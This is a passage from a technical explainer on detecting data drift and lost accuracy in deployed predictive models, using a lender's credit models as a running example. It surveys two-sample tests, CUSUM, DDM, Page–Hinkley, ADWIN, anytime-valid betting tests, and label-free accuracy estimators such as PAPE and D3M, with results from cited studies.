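The classifier two-sample test checks for drift by training a classifier to tell baseline cases from current ones. The lender labels baseline cases 0 and current cases 1, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed and each window supplies the same number of cases, the classifier should get about half of them right. It would then get 550 or more of 1,000 right by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The classifier can also rank the current cases by how unlike the baseline they are, which gives the engineer specific applications to read. It must be able to learn combinations of inputs. A plain logistic regression would miss the scrambled debts, because neither income nor debt has changed on its own.

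Joint tests can be less sensitive than single-input tests when only one input changes. Singh gradually shifted one of the 14 inputs, age, by up to 20 years. Separate KS tests detected the largest shift on up to 90 per cent of the days after it began and a logistic-regression classifier on up to 46 per cent, while MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. MMD uses similarities calculated from all 14 inputs, so a change in one makes little difference to them. The lender therefore has reason to run single-input tests for faults in one field and a joint test for faults in how fields fit together.

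Monitoring should also test the model's score, which combines 50 inputs into one number and gives more weight to the inputs that the model relies on. If an unused field changes, the scores stay the same. Testing the average score alone is not enough. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the average can stay the same when one input pushes applicants towards a lower risk estimate and another pushes them towards a higher one. Comparing the whole distribution of scores catches some of these cases.

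All of these tests can use only the data the lender has recorded. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that a model may end up being used mainly on one subgroup of the patients it was validated on, and that the attributes defining such a subgroup are often not measured. The lender would have the same problem if a comparison website began sending it riskier applicants and the software didn't record where each application came from.

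### Whether alarms predict lost accuracy

A large, well-measured change may have no effect on the outcome the model predicts. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider enters the market and runs a check on everybody. Each person's file gains one credit enquiry, and a model that treats recent enquiries as a sign of risk now rates everyone as riskier. The inputs and scores have shifted, but people are as likely to repay as before, so the model's predictions are worse. If the model had not used enquiries, the same change in the data would have set off an alarm without affecting the predictions.

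*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) shaped much of the later work. It compared how often different tests detected changes to sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The images were altered in ten or so ways, such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing examples of one class. The best method overall applied KS tests, with a Bonferroni correction, to the class probabilities produced by an image classifier. It detected 47 per cent of the shifts from 50 images and 79 per cent from 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 26 and 72 per cent. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected only 54 per cent of small shifts, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

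Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. When they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a circle and tested it on photographs from the other half, the drift test clearly flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. To identify harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues obtained human labels for the images that looked least like the baseline and checked the classifier's predictions against them. This method needs true labels, but only a hundredth or a thousandth as many as labelling every image would require.

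Real drift gave a similar result. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario, and a model trained to detect 14 findings. They used MMD to compare samples of 500 images from different months, based on a compressed version of each image together with the model's outputs. The test detected drift around the first wave of COVID-19, after some delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed.

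Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor way to detect drift, and their result also means that a hospital cannot rely on a drift alarm to detect lost performance. The stable AUC is less reassuring than it looks because the true outcomes came from software that read the radiologists' reports for the 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. A model that treated the new disease as ordinary pneumonia would have lost nothing on this measure. In simulated changes to the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the overall scores changed by less than 3 per cent, which hid larger changes in the scores for individual findings.

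In the simulations, the test was also more sensitive to some shifts than others. With 4,000 images per window, it detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30 per cent. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, even at 50 per cent. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) reports alarms that did coincide with drops in performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues trained a model on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks, and applied MMD to its outputs. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for blood clots. Both changes set off the alarm, and the model's AUC fell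 by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The alarm did not go off when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. It also did not go off for the pandemic as a whole, although tests on 14-day windows detected shifts in April 2020.

These results suggest that monitoring outputs can detect changes that matter, but they come from a few events in one city. They also depend on the measure used. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, while a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare deaths fell by 0.26.

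Laboratory evidence on input drift is mixed too. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* found no significant loss in its fraud data, but *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) found that input drift alone lowered accuracy for nearly every model on eight artificial and three real datasets. It divided the range of possible inputs into regions and moved the data from some regions to others. This is a much harsher test than a modest change in the mix of familiar applicants, because a model can be expected to do badly on cases unlike any it has learned from.

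*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines what alarms mean, using two chest X-ray classifiers and images altered in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. One monitor applied MMD to the classifiers' internal representation, the list of numbers that a network calculates from an image before producing its answers, and raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases. A second monitor applied MMD to the outputs and raised an alarm in 52 per cent. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms in only 3 to 7 per cent of trials.

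They then changed the network's internal representation in directions that its final layer multiplies by zero. The outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places, so the change could not have done any harm. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six trials and the output monitor in none. Two other classifiers with different designs gave the same result. On those two, the researchers also shifted the outputs directly, which made the predicted probabilities worse. The representation monitor raised no alarm in six trials, while the output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts.

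Badea and colleagues then tested whether the size of a drift signal could predict the size of the damage, using a type of alteration and a classifier that were both left out when fitting the prediction. They measured damage as the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The change in the average output probability predicted this increase with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average damage. Neither signal from the internal representation was reliably more accurate than that guess.

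The apparent advantage of monitoring outputs didn't carry over to the AUC. For that metric, the change in average probability had an error 1.6 times as large as guessing, and MMD on the representation did best. The Brier score and the change in average probability are both calculated from the probabilities, whereas the AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases. A lender that approves the safest 60 per cent of applicants cares about ranking, while one that sets interest rates from the estimated risk cares about the probabilities, so they might need different drift signals for the same model. The two original classifiers also had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75, though the two added later exceeded it.

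Some newer monitors, such as the one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), are designed to alert only when a shift makes the model worse. Most drift tests are not, which matters most where software retrains the model after every alarm. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, simulated this automatic retraining on four kinds of artificial data, with 500 runs for each kind. Each run had 1,000 cases and one sudden concept drift near the middle. The models learned continuously from new cases, but after an alarm they discarded what they had learned and started again.

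Alarms helped when the drift reversed the correct answers, but when it was mild, models that restarted after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with fewer errors in only two. Vaquet and Hinder chose sudden concept drift because an earlier study by Hinder and other colleagues had found that it harmed models most in artificial data. On real datasets, that study found that drift increased error only marginally and that concept drift was no more harmful than input drift. If most drift in live systems is similarly mild, a lender that retrains automatically after every alarm will often replace a working model with one trained on less data.

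## Tracking errors as true outcomes arrive

Drift tests on inputs and scores can only suggest that a model has become worse. Once true outcomes arrive, the lender can compare each prediction with what happened and track the error rate directly. It then has to decide whether a rise is more than chance. Ordinary statistical tests are a poor fit because they assume the data is checked once, while monitoring involves checking it repeatedly.

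### Repeated looks

Suppose the lender tests every day, at the 5 per cent level, whether that day's error rate is above normal. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent.

Repeated tests on overlapping data also accumulate false alarms, even though the tests are not independent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined a monitor for a language model that grades another model's outputs. Each time a new grade arrived, the monitor repeated a test at the 5 per cent significance level on a rolling window, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 apparent detections came before the change.

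The average time to a false alarm and the detection delay describe such a monitor better than a significance level does. The average time to a false alarm, also called the average run length, is 20 days for the daily test. The detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a real change and the alarm. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. To improve one without harming the other, the lender has to make better use of its data than the daily test does, since that test ignores outcomes from earlier days.

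### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps that evidence. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Suppose another of the lender's models decides whether a bank statement shows a regular salary. It normally gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, and the lender wants to know if this rises to 15 per cent. After each checked case, the lender updates a score:

new score = old score + ln(probability of this result at a 15% error rate / probability at a 10% error rate)

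An error adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.4055 to the score, and a correct answer adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.0572. If the new score is negative, the lender sets it to zero. About seven correct answers cancel one error. At a 10 per cent error rate there are nine correct answers for every error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 15 per cent there are fewer than six, so the score rises.

The lender sets the alarm at ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The score reaches this level when some run of recent cases is 100,000 times more probable at a 15 per cent error rate than at 10 per cent. If the rate is still 10 per cent, the chance that a run starting at any given case ever reaches this level is at most 1 in 100,000. A result Lorden published in 1971 implies that false alarms are then at least 100,000 cases apart on average. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*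 (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) restates this result.

At a 15 per cent error rate, the score gains 0.15 × 0.4055 − 0.85 × 0.0572 = 0.0122 per case on average, so it takes roughly 940 checked cases to reach the threshold. If clerks check a random 5 per cent of decisions, that means nearly 19,000 decisions, or about two weeks at 10,000 a week. Smaller rises take far longer, even with a CUSUM tuned to each one:

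| Error rate after the change | Checked cases | Decisions, if clerks check 5% | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 5,200 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 940 | 18,800 | 1.9 |
| 12% | 5,500 | 110,000 | 11 |
| 11% | 21,300 | 426,000 | 43 |

Label delay adds to the time a monitor needs to detect a drift. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured this effect on a monitor of a different design, which detected a concept drift after 1,300 cases when labels arrived at once, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. For the lender's loan model, nearly all of the wait is label delay. The lender approves about 6,000 loans a week, so if their default rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, little more than one day's loans would contain enough evidence to detect the change, but the lender would not have that evidence for a year.

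The lender must also choose in advance how large a rise to look for. If it tunes CUSUM to 15 per cent and the error rate rises only to 12, there are still slightly more than seven correct answers for every error, so the score tends to fall and only a chance run of errors will set off the alarm. Detection takes about twice as long as with a CUSUM tuned to 12 per cent.

The threshold of 11.5 is more cautious than necessary, because Lorden's result gives only a minimum for the average gap between false alarms. By a standard approximation, the gap in this example is nearer ten million cases than 100,000. A threshold of about 7 would reduce the gap to roughly 100,000 cases and shorten the delay to about 570. The lender can find such a threshold by simulating a long series of outcomes at a 10 per cent error rate and counting the false alarms.

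### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

To use CUSUM, the lender has to know the normal error rate. Three widely used methods estimate it from the stream of outcomes instead.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) summarises the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, as comparing the running error rate with its minimum. After i cases with an overall error rate p, the standard error is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores p and s from when p + s was lowest. It warns when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two of the stored standard errors, and raises an alarm at three. After an alarm, the count starts again.

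DDM detects a change more slowly after a long stable history. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 15 per cent after 5,000 cases, the alarm comes about 1,050 cases later. If the jump comes after 50,000 cases, the delay is about 2,900 cases, because the old results keep the average error rate low.

Page–Hinkley is a form of CUSUM. For each case it takes the error (1 or 0), subtracts the average error so far and a small tolerance, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total has climbed a set distance above its lowest point. For a simplified version that uses a fixed reference rate instead of the running average, *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) gives the expected delay after a sudden rise:

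delay ≈ threshold / (rise in error rate − tolerance)

With a threshold of 50 and a tolerance of 0.005, detecting a rise of five percentage points in the error rate takes about 1,100 cases, or 50/(0.05 − 0.005). The tolerance is meant to keep rises of half a percentage point or less from triggering an alarm.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is steady, which makes smaller differences detectable, and shrinks after a change. The lender therefore doesn't have to choose a window length.

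All three methods detect a large, sudden and lasting rise in errors most easily, and gradual change is harder to detect. The early part of a slow rise lifts the average against which DDM and Page–Hinkley compare later errors, as it does with a rolling baseline. ADWIN can compare this month's errors with those from several months ago if it has not dropped them, but it still can't detect the rise until the gap is wide enough.

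Recurring changes may end before an alarm comes. Suppose Christmas bonuses cause errors in the salary model's predictions for two weeks every December. The clerks check about 1,000 cases in that time, so a method with a delay of 940 cases would raise its alarm near the end of the two weeks. None of the three methods keeps a record of past episodes, so next December's alarm will look like a new fault. Oda's monitor can show that a change has recurred because it compares whole stretches of data. In a set of insect recordings made at changing temperatures, it found nearly the same relation between inputs and outcomes in three separate periods.

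### How the methods compare

Recent benchmarks disagree about which method is best. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten methods at their default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow.

Page–Hinkley did much worse in a second benchmark. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted changes into seven real datasets and tested 14 methods, always tuning them on datasets other than the test dataset. Page–Hinkley ranked near the bottom in almost every comparison, even after tuning. The most consistent methods were SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones.

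Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones in both benchmarks. In the second, ADWIN ranked lower on gradual changes than on sudden ones for all four kinds of inserted change, while DDM ranked higher. ADWIN's adjustable window therefore doesn't guarantee that it will handle slow decline better than other detectors.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the models are updated. In both benchmarks the model kept learning from every outcome, so its errors could fall again after a change, and a slow method might miss the change. The lender's models stay fixed between releases, so the errors would persist and a slow method would detect the change late. Cerqueira and colleagues also assumed that every label arrives immediately.

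A method's false-alarm rate can vary greatly with the model it monitors. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM raised a false alarm every 238,456 cases on average when it tracked a simple probabilistic classifier, and every 1,408 when it tracked a decision tree. A lender therefore learns little from another organisation's false-alarm rate and should use its own past outcomes to test each method.

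Adjusting the threshold does not always solve the problem. At default settings, DDM raised alarms in 80 per cent of Oda's runs that contained no change, and no setting that Oda tried removed its false alarms. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a threshold so high that it missed every example of one of the two kinds of concept drift tested. ADWIN missed 60 per cent of the same examples. Oda did only ten runs for each kind of stream, but Li's results were similar. After calibration, Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a real update of the grading model only 8 per cent of the time.

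All the error trackers that Oda calibrated also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. An error alarm therefore does not prove that concept drift has occurred, and the lender's student campaign could also trigger one.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true error rate if the lender calculates it once. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each outcome, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true rate. The lender can check the latest interval after every outcome and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

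The lender could get similar protection by running ordinary tests and giving each successive look a smaller share of the permitted 5 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this and got looser bounds than with a purpose-built confidence sequence, because the correction ignores how much successive looks have in common. With looser bounds, a real change would take longer to detect.

Many anytime-valid tests work like a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, case by case, that the error rate is above a tolerated level ε. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, update the wealth as follows:

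new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b(z − ε))

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and b is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. If ε = 0.10 and b = 0.556, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a correct answer by 0.944. If the true error rate is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5 per cent. Statisticians call the wealth process a test martingale.

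The multipliers 1.5 and 0.944 are the ratios from the CUSUM example, 0.15/0.10 and 0.85/0.90. Unlike CUSUM's score, which cannot fall below zero, the gambler's losses accumulate. If the error rate is 15 per cent from the first case, the wealth reaches 20 after about 245 cases. If the rate is 10 per cent for the first 1,000 cases and then rises to 15 per cent, the wealth will typically have shrunk to about 1/50,000 of a unit before the rise, and the alarm will come about 1,100 cases after it.

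Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay in detecting a change generally grows the later the change comes. In their experiments, they set each bet from past results and bet nothing while the average error was below the tolerated level, which limits losses. Using only a sliding window of recent results shortened the delay further but made false alarms more likely.

Estimates of how much delay the guarantee adds vary. Oda reports a delay 20 per cent longer than with repeated ordinary tests in one comparison, and 1.8 to 2.6 times as long in another. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared an anytime-valid monitor of calibration with seven standard methods at default settings on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after.

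| Method | Streams with a false alarm | Streams with a correct alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's monitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 cases |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 cases |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 case |

These figures are for a sudden change in all the inputs. Each method stopped after its first alarm, and Page–Hinkley's first alarm was nearly always false, so it had almost no correct ones. A likely reason for the false alarms is that its default threshold does not depend on the scale of the errors. When the change spread through the inputs in stages, the average delay was 1,919 cases for the anytime-valid monitor and 115 for ADWIN.

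ADWIN therefore did better on this test, but it has no guarantee for the whole stream. Farran points out that ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within a single window, while the number of implicit tests grows with the stream. A trial with 2,500 cases before the change can't show what happens over several years. The anytime-valid monitor's guarantee holds only if the stream is stable while nothing is wrong, and regular swings around paydays could violate that condition.

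### Alarms for harmful changes only

A valid test can still raise an alarm about a harmless change. Farran's monitor responds to any change in calibration, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried another kind of betting test, which checks for any departure from a stable distribution. Its evidence grew in much the same way whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful.

Their own risk monitor raises an alarm only when the average loss exceeds a tolerated level. The loss can be a simple count of errors or another measure, such as the Brier score. The lender would proceed as follows:

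1. Measure the loss on held-out cases and calculate an upper bound on the model's normal loss.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
3. After each new outcome, update a lower bound on the average loss since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the true average loss never exceeds the normal loss plus the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ. The lender chooses δ and divides it between the two bounds. The guarantee limits only false alarms, not how long the monitor takes to detect a real deterioration.

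The method makes few assumptions about the data. The loss must have known limits, so the method can track error counts but not unlimited financial losses. Cases must be independent, although their distribution may keep changing. The lender also needs true outcomes for a representative sample of the cases it cares about, and approved applicants alone may not provide one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of several image distortions, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though it would probably trouble people the least.

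The tolerance and the margins around the two estimates make the monitor slower to raise an alarm. In one simulation, a held-out set of 1,000 cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points between the measured error rate and its upper bound. If the lender had the same margin, a measured error rate of 10 per cent on its held-out set and a tolerance of five points, it would get an alarm only when the lower bound on the error rate after deployment passed 17.5 per cent.

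The average error rate since monitoring began also responds slowly after a long good period. If the error rate is 10 per cent for 5,000 checked cases and then jumps to 20, the overall average takes another 5,000 cases to reach 15 per cent, and the true average exceeds the tolerance only after that. Timans and colleagues test the current loss instead, which suits a lender that cares about this month's decisions.

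*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining delay for the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which received one labelled case per step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average loss passed the limit at step 600 and the alarm came at about step 800. In a test with a language model, harder questions began at step 200, the average loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530. A prediction-powered variant, which adds machine-generated labels, raised the alarm 30 to 40 steps sooner. Both versions had a permitted false-alarm probability of 25 per cent, and a lender that wanted 5 per cent would have to wait longer.

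## Estimating accuracy when outcomes are late or missing

Error trackers can't assess this week's loans until the outcomes arrive next year. For now the lender has this week's applications, the model's scores for them, and older loans whose outcomes it knows. Several methods use only this data to estimate how well the model is doing or to warn that it has got worse. Each makes up for the missing outcomes by assuming that something has stayed the same since the older loans.

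### Using the model's own scores

Confidence-based estimation treats each score as a true probability. Suppose the lender's salary model scores four bank statements 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and outputs yes if the score is at least 0.5. A score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance of a regular salary, so an output of no has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

| Score | Answer | Chance that the answer is right |
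|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.75 |

The expected accuracy is therefore 75 per cent. The lender can estimate other metrics in the same way. It should expect 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 of the three yes answers to be right, so the estimated precision is 2.3/3, or 77 per cent. For the loan model, the average score of the approved applicants is an estimate of their default rate.

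The scores also show how much the accuracy could vary by chance. The probability that all four answers are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30 per cent. With 10,000 independent cases and the same mix of scores, the accuracy would be within 0.8 percentage points of 75 per cent about 95 times in 100.

That narrow range assumes that the scores are calibrated. If each answer is right ten percentage points less often than its score implies, the true accuracy is 65 per cent, but the estimate is still 75. The lender can correct the scores using old cases with known outcomes, but *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) points out that the calibration error typically returns when the inputs drift.

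Suppose the loan model gives a score of 0.10 to two groups of borrowers: those with long credit histories, 5 per cent of whom default, and those with short histories, 20 per cent of whom default. If borrowers with long histories outnumber the others two to one, 10 per cent default overall and the score is correct. If the student campaign reverses that ratio, 15 per cent default, so a score of 0.10 now understates the risk even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

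Even so, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that the plain average of the confidence values did better than more complex estimators in many cases on artificial data with input drift. The best estimator depended heavily on the case.

### Reweighting old cases

Importance weighting uses the model's errors on old cases instead of its confidence. In an earlier example, a model misjudged 2 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 10 per cent of those with short ones, and the mix of applicants shifted from 80–20 to 50–50. The lender weights each old case with a long history by 50/80 = 0.625 and each one with a short history by 50/20 = 2.5. Without any new outcomes, this gives the correct error rate of 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 6 per cent.

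With 50 inputs there are too many combinations to count. The lender can instead train a classifier to tell old cases from current ones, as in the classifier two-sample test. If the classifier gives an old case a probability h of being current, the weight is:

weight = (number of old cases / number of current cases) × h / (1 − h)

If there are equal numbers of old and new cases, an old case with h = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, because cases like it are four times as common now.

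Weighting makes the estimate noisier by making it depend more on fewer cases. After a move from 80–20 to 50–50, 10,000 old cases give an estimate about as precise as 6,400 unweighted cases would. After a move to 20–80, the equivalent is about 3,100.

### PAPE

Białek and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method they call Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It uses the weights to recalibrate the scores for the current population:

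1. Train a classifier to tell old cases from current ones, and calculate a weight for each old case.
2. Using the weighted old cases, fit a second model that predicts the outcome from the score alone.
3. Apply this second model to the current scores.
4. Calculate the expected accuracy, or another metric, from the corrected scores.

In the example with a score of 0.10, the old long-history cases get a weight of 0.5 and the short-history cases a weight of 2. The weighted default rate is 15 per cent, so PAPE replaces 0.10 with 0.15. PAPE uses the corrected scores only to estimate performance, so the lender's decisions don't change. Białek and colleagues prove that, for accuracy and similar averages, the expected estimate is off by no more than the calibration error that remains after the correction.

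The researchers tested PAPE on US census data from 50 states, using five tasks such as predicting whether a person has a high income or a job. They trained five types of model on data from 2015, used 2016 as the labelled baseline, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 cases. After removing small datasets and models that did worse than guessing, they had 959 model-dataset combinations and 36,557 batches.

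They divided each error by the amount the metric typically varies by chance in a batch of 2,000. For a model with 90 per cent accuracy, this amount is about 0.7 percentage points.

| Method | How it estimates performance | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeats the baseline figure | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | Trains a model on current predictions and tests it on old outcomes | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
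| Confidence optimal transport | Matches current scores to old outcomes | 2.10 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | Counts current cases above a confidence level set on old ones | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidence | Converts a change in average confidence into a change in performance | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Confidence-based estimation | Uses scores calibrated on old cases | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
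| Importance weighting | Reweights old errors | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | Uses scores recalibrated for current cases | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. PAPE had the smallest average error on all three metrics, though its lead over importance weighting and ordinary confidence-based estimation is modest. Most of its remaining error comes from chance variation. Even if a model's underlying performance never changed and an estimator matched it exactly, the average error would be about 0.8.

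Repeating the baseline figure was accurate enough when performance moved by less than two units, and PAPE's advantage was greatest when performance changed a lot. Census records also suit PAPE because they have few inputs, and its weights become hard to estimate when there are many.

### Disagreement between models

If two models fit the past equally well and give different answers to a new case, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement monitors therefore treat a rise in such conflicts as a sign that the model is getting worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces one called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It needs a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case, and the deployed model answers according to their average. The lender would use it as follows:

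1. Train the network on labelled data.
2. Draw a random sample of, say, 20 held-out cases. Draw many alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores and count how often each set disagrees with the deployed model. Record the highest disagreement rate.
3. Repeat the second step many times to learn which rates are normal.
4. Do the same with 20 current cases, and raise an alarm if the highest rate is among the top 10 per cent of the normal ones.

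Suppose three alternative sets disagree with the deployed model on one, three and two of the 20 current cases. The highest disagreement rate is 15 per cent. If only one in ten old samples reached 25 per cent, the current rate is too low to trigger an alarm.

Unlike some earlier disagreement methods, D3M needs neither the training data nor further training once the model is released, which helps where privacy rules restrict storing old records. It raises an alarm but does not estimate how much accuracy has fallen.

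The researchers tested it on three datasets where a shift was known to have made models worse: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer collection of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each method raised an alarm when given 10, 20 or 50 unlabelled cases, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

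| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11 / 36 / 66 | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 / 12 / 27 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 |
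| H-divergence | 15 / 26 / 37 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

The benefit of using disagreement is clearest on the photographs. The new images look so much like the old ones that, given 50 of them, the classifier two-sample test raised an alarm only 4 per cent of the time, while D3M did so 74 per cent of the time. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, had a higher detection rate than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and trains new models during monitoring. D3M was also erratic on the heart disease records, where its detection rate was lower with 20 cases than with 10 and, with 50 cases, had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

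A fourth test used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance fell sharply, and all the methods detected the shift.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose the lender receives the same set of applications in two years. In the first year, 10 per cent of the approved applicants default. In the second, unemployment rises after they have applied, and 15 per cent default. The inputs, the scores and the old cases are identical, so any method that uses only these will give the same estimate in both years. An estimate of 10 per cent would be five points too low in the second year, and an estimate of 12.5 per cent would be wrong by 2.5 points in both.

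No method that uses only the inputs can avoid this, because the inputs are compatible with any P(Y|X). The same applications could come from people who all repay or people who all default. Białek and colleagues therefore state that the task is impossible without assumptions about the shift, and they assume that P(Y|X) stays the same. As a result, PAPE cannot detect pure concept drift, and neither can importance weighting or confidence-based estimation.

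Measuring disagreement does not solve this problem. D3M draws all its alternative answers from a network trained on old outcomes, so they can agree with one another and all be out of date. The proof that disagreement corresponds to lost accuracy also assumes that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. Even if it has not, the method can fail when the model is poorly trained, because the model's plausible alternatives may disagree as much on old cases as on current ones. No number of current cases will then make detection reliable.

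*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses outside information by comparing the deployed model's predictions with a reference built partly from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The paper reports better estimates than existing methods under distribution shift. A foundation model could help with unfamiliar images, but its training data would not include a later rise in unemployment.

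Weighting also requires old cases that resemble the current ones. If the lender relaxes its rules and approves people it would once have rejected, it has no outcomes from similar past borrowers to weight.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

A pipeline fault can also violate the assumption, as the failed join at the streaming service did. Leest and colleagues measured how much this distorts accuracy estimates for the service's model. They simulated a change in behaviour by increasing the share of less active users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of users.

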